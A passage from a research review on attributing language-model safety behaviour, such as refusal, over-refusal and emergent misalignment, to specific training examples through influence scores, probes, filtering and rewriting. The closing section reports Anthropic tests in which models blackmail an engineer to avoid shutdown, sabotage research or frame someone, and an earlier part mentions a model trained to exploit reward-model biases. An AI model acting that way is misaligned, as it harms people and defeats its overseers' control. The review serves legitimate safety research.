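The removal experiment is the clearest evidence that the data was a cause, because removing only 8% of the pairs, with the objective unchanged, eliminated most of the failure. The rest could come from lower-ranked harmful pairs or from some effect of DPO on the other data.

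Swapping a pair's labels should produce a larger fall than removing the pair, even if the original labels were sound. At the start of DPO, reversing the labels exactly reverses the pair's gradient. Removing a pair takes away a push toward compliance, while swapping its labels also adds an equal push toward refusal, so swapping changes the first update twice as much. The larger fall therefore doesn't establish that many pairs had the wrong labels, which is how Goodfire interprets it. Some of the original labels may have been sound, since people disagree about whether a model should write rude comedy.

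The 84% comes from a much larger change to the data. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them to decide which to accept. For each model, the researchers calculated what share of its accepted responses was among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would have removed about 37% of the data, or 140,000 pairs. The result therefore doesn't show that knowing which model wrote a response is more useful than ranking the pairs one by one. Still, dropping those models' responses is a simple fix for developers, and it didn't reduce accuracy on mathematics problems.

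Of the other two repairs, removing pairs barely changed performance in mathematics and instruction following, while swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless questions.

#### Comparison with other rankings

Xiao and Aranguri tested two other ways of ranking the pairs. The first scored each pair by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two responses. The second was LESS, a gradient-based method they adapted to DPO. It trains a small add-on to the model on 5% of the data, then compares the gradient of the DPO loss on each training pair with the gradients on 150 pairs that show the failure. Unlike the probe, LESS takes the training objective into account.

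This didn't give the probe a clear advantage. It did best when the researchers removed or swapped 30,000 pairs, but LESS and the GPT-5-mini judge both did better for the smallest removal. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe, which required the two checkpoints to write 3.2 million answers and GPT-5-mini to grade them. LESS shares that cost because it relied on the same 150 requests, but the judge needs no such preparation. The judge could therefore be the cheapest for a developer who wants to investigate only one failure.

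### Pairs intended to teach refusal

The probe works only if the researcher already knows which failure to look for. To find unknown failures, Xiao and Aranguri sampled user prompts and training pairs at random, calculated the similarity between each prompt's change in behavior and each pair, and clustered the results. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered. In one, the training pairs rewarded compliance, as expected. In the other, the accepted responses were refusals and the rejected ones complied, so these pairs should have taught the model the opposite of what it learned.

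The dataset thus rewarded both compliance and refusal, but training on it made the model more compliant, at least for requests with a distractor. Pairs that reward compliance may have outnumbered those that reward refusal. The refusal pairs may also have been poorly suited to teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. For example, one of the five pairs that the probe ranked lowest rewards declining to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, which does little to prepare a model to refuse a request for disinformation. Or few of the refusal pairs may have had prompts with formatting instructions, so the model learned to refuse only when there were none. Removing the refusal pairs and retraining would show whether they had reduced the harm or had no effect. Counting the refusals in this dataset would have been a poor way to predict the model's behavior.

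### Which bad advice causes the most misalignment

To study robustness to further training, Paulo and colleagues took a version of OLMo 3 that had completed only its SFT stage and ran more SFT on it with the bad career advice described earlier. They then asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. Another model rated ten answers to each question from 0 to 9 for agreement with human values, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. More than 95% of the original model's answers were acceptable, but after training on the bad advice, about 45% were misaligned.

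Their influence scores don't depend on one fixed answer. For each question, the researchers compared the ten ratings with their average and used the differences as weights, so an example scored high if it made the worse answers more likely relative to the better ones. They calculated the scores with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of the data and retrained. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses:

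| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Each condition had 12 training runs, which combined four random initializations with three data orders. This repetition matters because the differences are small. With 440 answers per run, random variation in the answers alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be due to chance. With 12 runs per condition, the standard error is about 1 point, although variation between training runs adds to that. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant hardly changed the results.

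The examples therefore differ in how much they contribute to misalignment, but removing the worst fifth is a poor fix because it left about 40% of the answers misaligned. A model trained only on the low-scoring examples also becomes misaligned. Still, the scores appear to be informative across the whole range. When the researchers split the data into ten equal parts by influence and trained a separate model on each, the misalignment rate mostly followed the ranking.

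What makes an example influential is less clear. One of the highest-scoring responses tells someone in digital marketing to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the lowest recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not clearly malicious. The most influential advice tended to be more obviously wrong and more overconfident. However, a language model's ratings of the examples on these and similar properties predicted the results of retraining less well than the influence scores did. Some of the difference in the examples' effects may also come from how well the model learns the task itself. After training on the least influential fifth, the share of bad answers to career questions fell from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

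#### Recognizing harmful data and finding the cause

All of the advice was bad, which puts a harmfulness classifier at a disadvantage, so Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's selection, even though WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice.

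In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on a mix of 250 harmful examples and 4,750 harmless ones. Their method ranks each training example by comparing the model's internal states, and the gradients with respect to those states, on that example and on a harmful answer. Nearly all of the 100 top-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 6% to 23% for ordinary influence functions. As in the same researchers' earlier test, the harmful examples as a group caused the unsafe behavior. With them in the training data, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 100%. But the researchers tested the ranking only on detection. They did not retrain the models without the top-ranked examples, so the study doesn't show whether those examples contributed more than the other harmful ones.

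#### Whether the rankings carry over to other models

Paulo and colleagues also tested ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. All ten became more misaligned after training on bad advice, and for each one, removing the most influential fifth of the training examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. Influence scores computed on another model were usually less effective for filtering than the model's own, but they still helped somewhat. Scores from one model could work well on a second even when the second model's scores worked poorly on the first. Other developers could therefore start from a published list of harmful examples, but they would still need to retrain their own model to check it.

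### Scoring against a concept instead of one answer

Most influence studies use the log-probability of one fixed answer as $f$. This value depends on every word of the answer, including words unrelated to why it is unsafe. *Concept Influence* gives an example in which a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by encouraging violence, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law in passing. The researchers grouped the training data by topic, and ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and dining. Examples that share vocabulary with the answer can therefore outrank those that taught the model to encourage violence.

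Their alternative uses a probe direction $v$ for a trait such as "evil", so that $f$ becomes

$$f(\theta) = v^\top a(x, \theta)$$

where $a(x, \theta)$ is the activation at a chosen layer when the model processes the test text $x$. The rest of the formula stays the same. For the revenge question, the highest scores now went to groups about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. The test text still plays a part, but its individual words matter less because $f$ measures only how strongly they activate the trait.

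The method takes as much computation as ordinary influence functions. Dropping the curvature, along with the terms that relate activations to parameters, leaves a much simpler score called projection difference:

$$v^\top \big[ a(x, y) - a(x, y') \big]$$

Here $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is what the model would have written before fine-tuning. Goodfire's score for preference pairs has nearly the same form, with the rejected response in place of $y'$. An even simpler version, the vector filter, omits $y'$, so it does not measure whether an example would teach the model anything new. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142 and the full method took 1,170, excluding the time needed to estimate the curvature.

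The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. The full method reduced the "evil" trait, as rated by a language model, more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. The scores that required less compute often did about as well as influence functions when the training data resembled the behavior being tested. They were less reliable for faulty mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. Incorrect mathematics doesn't resemble evil behavior, even if training on many examples of it produces that behavior, so a method based only on resemblance is likely to miss it.

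Paulo and colleagues reduce the effect of shared wording without using a concept direction. They compare many answers to the same question, so wording common to the better and worse answers largely cancels out in their scores. The concept method also depends on the direction representing the intended concept, which researchers need to check separately, for example by adding the direction to the activations, as Goodfire did.

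#### A test on ordinary chat data

The same researchers also used OASST1, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. SFT on the English part raised Qwen2-7B's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

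Some of this improvement, which appears to have no downside, probably comes from the smaller amount of training. In these experiments, the "evil" score tended to rise with the amount of data, so even training on a random 5% of the data might have left the model close to its starting point. The harm was also slight to begin with. The vector filter beat the full method here, although the full method had done better on the deliberately harmful datasets. *Concept Influence* recommends the scores that take less compute when the training data and the tested behavior are similar, and gradients when they differ.

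### A different loss on the same tokens

In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues looked for the source of toxic language in pretraining data, and changed the loss as well as the data. They first trained a small Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text, removed the examples with the most influence on toxic sentences, and trained again. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

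They then refined the scores by subtracting each example's influence on harmless sentences and by scoring individual tokens, since a long document may contain only one offensive passage. This time they left the documents in place and changed how the loss treats the selected tokens, which made up 2% of the total. If $T$ is the set of selected positions in a document, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

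With $\lambda = 0$, the model still reads the selected tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. With $\lambda = 1$, training actively lowers their probability. The researchers compared several versions of a model with 410 million parameters by the share of test prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic:

| Tokens selected | Treatment in the loss | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
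|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 57.5% |
| By plain influence scores | Penalized | 43.4% |
| By the refined scores | Ignored | 26.3% |
| By the refined scores | Penalized | 8.5% |

Choosing better tokens under the same loss made a large difference, and so did changing the loss on the same tokens. A study that only removed data would have missed the second effect. The penalty also improved resistance to jailbreaks that add an optimized string of characters to the prompt. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time against the penalized model and about 40% of the time against both the original model and one trained with DPO. Ability on ordinary text declined slightly. The models were small pretrained models that never learned to refuse requests, so the results apply to toxic language, not refusals.

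### Whether the data that breaks safety mirrors the data that builds it

All of these studies trace how a model became less safe, so they give only indirect evidence about where safe behavior comes from. The swapping experiment gives some support to the idea that it comes from the opposite kind of example, since pairs that had weakened OLMo 2's refusals strengthened them once the labels were reversed. Under DPO, swapping the labels of a single preference pair roughly reverses its effect on the model.

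OLMo 2 already refused the harmful requests before DPO began, so removing the harmful pairs preserved an ability it had acquired earlier. The experiment identified what had overridden the refusals, but not which pretraining documents or SFT examples had produced them. Identifying those sources would require removing the candidates and checking whether the model then complied.

Harmless fine-tuning data, such as school mathematics problems, may also weaken refusals. A mathematics problem has no safe counterpart that a developer could add to make the model more robust. The damage probably comes from changes to parameters that refusals depend on, so it reveals little about how the model learned to refuse.

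The number of examples needed doesn't settle the question either, because similarly small sets can remove refusals or create them. Two hundred and fifty harmful examples were enough to destroy Llama 2's refusals, and 256 safety examples in Kim and Kim's experiments were enough to make a base model refuse nearly all plain harmful requests. Both sets may have elicited behavior the models had already learned. The base model was much less resistant to harder attacks, and none of the removal experiments on chat models looked for the data that produces such resistance.

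Success also depends on how concentrated the cause is. The methods here worked when a limited set of examples was responsible, as with OLMo 2's preference pairs, or when researchers had planted the harmful data. But *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, for ordinary behaviors of OLMo 3, filtering rarely beat random removal. The causes of unwanted behavior can be diffuse too. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports that another group found sycophancy spread so widely through a preference dataset that probes could not filter it out without removing much of the data.

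### Whether a repair under DPO says anything about SFT

Removing 30,000 pairs made DPO safer for OLMo 2, but this doesn't show that SFT on the same data would have been safe. The SFT checkpoint refused the test prompts, but it had trained on other data. A direct test would start from that checkpoint and run SFT on the accepted responses from all 378,000 pairs.

The result is hard to predict. Compliance might well increase, because many of the accepted responses comply with crude or harmful requests and SFT would teach the model to reproduce them. But SFT, unlike DPO, would not make the rejected refusals less likely. The two objectives could also respond to different examples. A pair in which both responses comply contributes little to the failure under DPO, because the responses barely differ in compliance, but SFT would still train on the accepted response as an example of compliance. A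 filter tuned to the differences within pairs could therefore leave many harmful SFT examples in place.

Some evidence suggests that an unwanted behavior can depend on whether a model is trained with SFT or DPO. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, then tested whether it would also exploit biases missing from the training data. It did so less after SFT on high-reward responses than after DPO on pairs of high- and low-reward responses. The SFT run had no low-reward responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Still, the result suggests that an example with a strong effect under DPO may not have the same effect under SFT.

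For reinforcement learning, it is uncertain whether attribution methods can even identify the training examples that caused a behavior. Nautiyal planted a harmless behavior in a model with 1.5 billion parameters by giving extra reward to responses that contained a made-up word. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the rewarded responses and retraining made the behavior 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. This confirmed that the rewarded responses caused the behavior, but the attribution methods mostly picked out the training steps with the largest gradients. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone, which ignores the behavior, did at least as well as the best attribution method in two of three runs. When Nautiyal scored individual responses instead of whole steps, the results varied between training runs and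 even between fresh samples from the same model.

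## Tracing refusal and other safe behavior to training examples

If a limited set of examples taught a model to refuse, retraining without them should produce a model that complies. Rosser and Lee tested this on OLMo 3 for refusal and six other behaviors in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). Refusal was the only behavior they could clearly reduce by choosing which examples to remove.

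### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

Retraining takes most of the compute in such an experiment, so Rosser and Lee ran a scaled-down version of OLMo 3's SFT. They started with the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on 100 billion tokens that include a lot of mathematics, code and instructions. They trained it on a 1% sample of the Think SFT data, about 25,000 documents, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small number of additional ones. A judge model rated 49% of the resulting model's responses as usable assistant answers, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained model and 98% for the published Think model after SFT.

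The seven behaviors were using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. Each had a test of 100 questions, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored against a rubric. Four methods ranked the training documents for each behavior:

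- EK-FAC estimated each document's influence.
- A probe scored each document's activations. To build it, a larger OLMo model wrote responses that strongly showed the behavior and others that strongly lacked it, and a logistic regression learned to tell them apart.
- An activation method, adapted from Goodfire's, compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on a document and on the test questions.
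- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each document and scored it from −5 to 5.

Rosser and Lee removed the top-ranked 10% of documents, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained the model and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number of documents at random. For behaviors other than refusal, the rankings rarely did better than chance. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contain "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Deleting the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce bold text in the model's answers either.

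Removing the documents that the probe had flagged for ethical frameworks reduced that behavior, but the training run had failed. The model also scored like the midtrained one on everything else, so it had apparently not become much of an assistant. Measuring only one behavior would have made the filter look effective.

Refusal may be the exception because the sample contained few safety examples. Safety collections supply about 4% of the prompts in OLMo 3's full SFT data, so the sample probably held around 1,000 of them. A good ranking can put nearly all of these in the top 2,500, while removing 2,500 documents at random leaves about 900 in place. Removing almost every refusal also avoids the redundancy problem, because few examples remain to teach the same behavior.

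Two further tests suggest that these documents caused the refusals. When Rosser and Lee trained the midtrained model only on coding problems, it still presented both sides and leaned liberal, but it refused no more than before. They then added the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Refusals came back and were more common than in the model trained without the top-ranked 10%.

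This is good evidence that the data matters, but it doesn't test the ranking, because the experiment didn't include a random quarter for comparison. A random quarter would have contained about 250 safety prompts, roughly as many as Kim and Kim used to make a base model refuse, so it might have restored refusal too.

### A control with a known cause

Filtering can fail because the behavior has no limited source, or because the ranking is poor. To check the rankings, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 documents:

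| Method of removal | Misaligned answers | Harmful share of the removed documents |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.7% | – |
| Random | 13.9% | 50% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% | 71% |
| Activation method | 6.1% | 68% |
| Probe | 2.7% | 76% |
| LLM judge | 0% | 97% |
| True source labels | 0% | 100% |

Random removal leaves the proportion of bad advice unchanged, but misalignment still fell by almost 5 points, presumably because the model trained on less bad advice. Removal using EK-FAC lowered misalignment by less than 2 points more than that. Each figure was measured on 800 answers, so the difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone. EK-FAC therefore barely passed the control, and we can learn little about the OLMo behaviors from its failure on them. The failures of the judge and the probe are more informative.

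EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment. The activation method may have found the more damaging examples, or the difference may come from variation between training runs.

The control was easy in that half of the documents were harmful and each method could remove as many documents as there were harmful ones. In earlier tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, influence methods that worked at this concentration failed when 8% of the data was harmful. A control with 4% harmful documents would better match the share of safety prompts in OLMo's data.

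### Whether fine-tuning teaches refusal or elicits it

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviors were in the model before SFT began. On this view, midtraining gives the model one or more assistant personas, each a bundle of habits, and SFT on almost any assistant data elicits the whole bundle. They also consider that SFT may teach the behaviors, with every document contributing a little. Filtering would fail under either explanation, so they looked for the behaviors in the midtrained model.

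Rosser and Lee first started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening in its training data. For several behaviors, either this or counting only usable answers closed the whole gap between the midtrained and fine-tuned models. A gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, and the opening didn't increase refusals at all. They also took responses from the published Think model, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and let both models continue. The midtrained model also produced most of the behaviors, but not refusal or validating feelings, and Rosser and Lee conclude that SFT probably taught those two.

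That can't fully explain what filtering can remove, since validating feelings was hard to filter out. Refusals may be easier to find. A refusal to provide a weapon is easy to recognize, while a sympathetic tone can occur in a reply about anything.

Midtraining complicates the comparison because its data includes Tülu 3, an instruction collection that the SFT data partly reuses. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some of the work from a checkpoint before midtraining, which needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better from this checkpoint, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow slice of the data brought out less of the assistant behavior. Both results are consistent with midtraining having supplied much of that behavior. Rosser and Lee did not repeat the filtering test for refusal.

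One reader of the study objected that whatever evokes a persona might be spread through the text in ways nobody can interpret, as in experiments where a trait survives the removal of every example that seems to carry it. One of the study's authors thought this reasonable, but suspected that in those experiments an expert would notice a slight slant in every document. Another reader tried to replicate the bold-text result with Claude's help. The midtrained model already used bold in 69% of answers, not 29%, and removing bold from the right documents did reduce it. The attempt was quick and may have used different questions, but it makes the result less secure. An author also agreed with a reader that the findings don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

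#### Refusals before any fine-tuning

Any claim that SFT teaches refusal must account for the fact that base models also refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

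Kissane and colleagues then studied the mechanism using the refusal direction from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. That paper had found that base models already represent this direction, but it assumed that they don't refuse. When Kissane and colleagues removed the direction from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusals almost disappeared. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. In those two models, chat training seems mostly to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base models already had.

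ChatGPT's refusals in the pretraining data could explain why base models refuse, but LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, though, and removing the direction did not stop them. Adding the direction taken from the base model itself often made the model claim that it did not understand the request or was incapable of it. Some apparent refusals by base models may therefore be closer to confusion.

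These findings don't necessarily contradict the OLMo result. Rosser and Lee studied a different model and scored refusing and redirecting together, which is narrower than opening with "I cannot". Pretraining may teach a model to recognize harmful requests and sometimes decline them, while the SFT examples teach it to do so reliably and in a particular form. If so, filtering the SFT data would remove only the reliability and the particular form.

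### Rewriting responses instead of removing them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting training examples with rewriting the responses in those same examples. They fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction examples and used EK-FAC to rank the examples by influence on a target behavior. They then took 1,600 examples (2.5%) from each end of the ranking and tested four changes separately: deleting the examples, doubling their weight in the loss, replacing their responses with ones that showed the behavior, and replacing their responses with ones that showed its opposite. They kept the order of the data fixed and made the same changes to random examples as controls.

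Their main target was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and is told that a fictional character has none. In a bottom-ranked example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" and gets a confident comparison.

Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight or the number of examples didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

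| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. For the larger OLMo, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68% when the bottom-ranked examples were rewritten. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

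#### The same test on safety refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B, with refusals of harmful prompts as the target. They measured safety early in fine-tuning, while the scores were still rising. Without any change to the data, the model scored 79.2 on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, and 84.1 on HarmBench. Higher scores are safer:

| Change to 1,600 examples | WildJailbreak: top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random | HarmBench: top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random |
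|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten as refusals | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Rewritten as compliance | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Weight doubled | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Deleted | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |

Attaching refusals to random prompts had almost no effect on resistance to jailbreaks, but attaching them to the top-ranked prompts raised it by about 9 points. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online, the score rose from 69.3 to 75.0.

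Teaching the model to comply was far easier. Replacing the responses to 1,600 random prompts with stock phrases, such as a promise to comply, cut the WildJailbreak score by more than half, even though the phrases contained no harmful content. Some of that drop may come from the judge counting an empty promise as compliance. Ranking examples by influence gave no clear advantage here. Random examples lowered scores about as much as the top-ranked ones on WildJailbreak and slightly more on DAN, but much less on HarmBench.

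The gain from refusals came with a drop in the XSTest score, from 51.6 to 25.2 with the top-ranked examples. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, but the score fell to the same level when the rewritten responses complied, so the drop must reflect more than over-refusal.

#### Why this doesn't confirm the influence estimates

Deleting training examples directly tests what an influence score predicts, and here the prediction failed. On all five collections of harmful requests, removing 1,600 random examples left the model slightly less safe than removing the 1,600 ranked as contributing most to refusal. The differences were only 1 to 3 points, so they may be noise, but they don't support the ranking.

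The predicted effect of rewriting a response depends on the new response's score minus the old one's, but the ranking contains only the old scores. If a refusal had about the same influence regardless of the prompt, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples should give the largest gain, because their original responses were estimated to do the most harm. This held for abstention in three of the four models. For safety, rewriting the top-ranked examples gave the larger gain, so either the new responses' scores differ between prompts or the estimates are wrong.

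Luo and colleagues make the narrower claim that the ranking finds examples with leverage, meaning places in the dataset where a different response would change the model a lot. Both ends of the ranking contained many prompts related to unanswerable questions, which would explain why rewriting either end worked. The method therefore seems to find prompts where the choice between answering and declining matters, but it is less reliable for determining whether the original response contributed to the behavior. An example can also be relevant to the topic without having much leverage. In OLMo 2 1B, rewriting examples selected by a probe for unanswerable questions helped much less, probably because many already contained abstentions.

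Replacement also worked better than deletion in Google DeepMind's Gemini experiments. The researchers point out that a replacement is a larger update and leaves the mix of prompts unchanged. But even a small replacement could have side effects. In one experiment, they trained Gemini 3 Flash on the responses in OLMo's data, except for 89 safety prompts (less than 1% of the data) that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused or that had refusals in OLMo's data. For those prompts they used Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, which made the trained model more likely to blackmail in the contrived test scenario. The blackmail results were noisy, but they suggest that safety examples from another model can pass on behavior other than refusal.

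### Tracing refusal through a model's internal features

A single score per example can't show what kind of refusal the example teaches. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to break the score down by topic. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognizable topics, such as violent scenes or fraud.

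The method has four steps:

1. Select the 75 features, out of 12,288, whose average activation differs most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" as the start of the response from those features.
3. Train the model for one step on a single example, and measure how the features and the log-probability change on the evaluation prompts.
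4. Calculate how those changes would alter the formula's weights.

If $X$ holds the feature activations for all prompts and $Y$ the log-probabilities, the weights are

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

which is ridge regression, with $\lambda$ keeping the weights small. Since $W$ has an exact formula, its change under small changes $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$ is easy to approximate. An example can change the weights in two ways, by altering how the model represents the prompts ($\Delta X$) or by making refusal more or less likely ($\Delta Y$). The overall score is $\langle \Delta W, W \rangle$. It is positive when the example reinforces the existing weights, including those that favor compliance, so a high score doesn't mean that the example makes the model refuse more.

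Habibi and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 200 training examples, half refusals and half harmless answers. Most of the features with the largest weights respond to harmful content, but their weights predicted compliance. For a feature that detects requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups, this reflected a real weakness. The model refused 32% of the 50 prompts that activated the feature most, compared with 43% overall. Other weights were artifacts of fitting a linear formula to a complicated behavior.

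Single examples also affected unrelated topics. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog increased the weight toward refusal on violent scenes, as expected, but also on requests about religious groups, and it moved requests about copyright permission toward compliance. Training on a refusal to answer a crude sexual question mainly pushed a feature for ordinary harmless questions toward refusal, so examples like this could cause over-refusal.

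To test this, the researchers removed examples whose main effect seemed misplaced and retrained. A judge model graded answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Training data | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| After automatic removal | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
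| After removal reviewed by people | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The reviewed removal reduced over-refusal and kept almost all of the gain on harmful requests. But its 4.5-point advantage in accuracy is nine answers out of 200, comes from one training run, and was not compared with removing examples at random. The automatic removal, which used only the scores, improved accuracy by one answer.

The linear formula also approximates the model poorly. On new prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 64% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% to 68% for always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers also started every training refusal with "I can't provide this.", the phrase the method measures, so the scores may be better at tracing where the model learned the phrase than where it learned when to refuse.

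### Whether these examples make refusal robust

Of these studies, only Luo and colleagues' reports separate results for jailbreaks. Rosser and Lee asked harmful questions without any attack, so their experiment shows which documents a model needs in order to refuse at all. Habibi and colleagues drew some prompts from WildJailbreak but did not report those results separately. None of the three tested whether refusals persist after further training.

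A model that refuses dependably can still lose some of that behavior when it is fine-tuned on harmless data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this effect in chat models, seven of which were trained with LoRA. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. Task-specific data mostly had little effect, although school mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one OLMo model. The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so they had kept the ability to recognize harm but lost some of the refusal behavior, which is the part that SFT seems to supply.

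In that study, runs that differed only in random seed varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. This variation is larger than most of the effects of deletion and filtering described here, so a robustness test would need repeated runs. A direct test would be to train several models with and without the refusal documents that Rosser and Lee identified, then compare their resistance to jailbreaks before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

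## Changing the content and style of the data while the objective stays fixed

Deleting a training example can show that a model's behavior depends on it, but not which part of the example matters. To find out, researchers can keep the objective fixed and change what the responses contain, who wrote them or how the requests look.

### Adding reasons to safe responses

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced a failure called agentic misalignment. In tests for this failure, the model works as an agent in a fictional company and can protect itself or its assigned goal by acting unethically. For example, it may read emails showing that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Some earlier models blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same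 work, *Teaching Claude why*. These tests measure whether safe behavior generalizes to unfamiliar situations, not whether it withstands jailbreaks.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers had Claude generate similar scenarios, collected responses and kept about 10,000 in which the assistant behaved well. Supervised fine-tuning on these responses lowered the rate only to 15%, despite the close match with the tests.

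The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they deleted before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. These responses discussed ethics at more length, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

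Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. The assistant behaves well in both datasets, so something else in the text must explain the result, but the extra instruction could have changed much more than the reasons. The 8,000-transcript control matches the number of responses but not their length. Anthropic's shorter account describes rewriting the responses to include deliberation, while the longer one describes sampling new responses under a different instruction.

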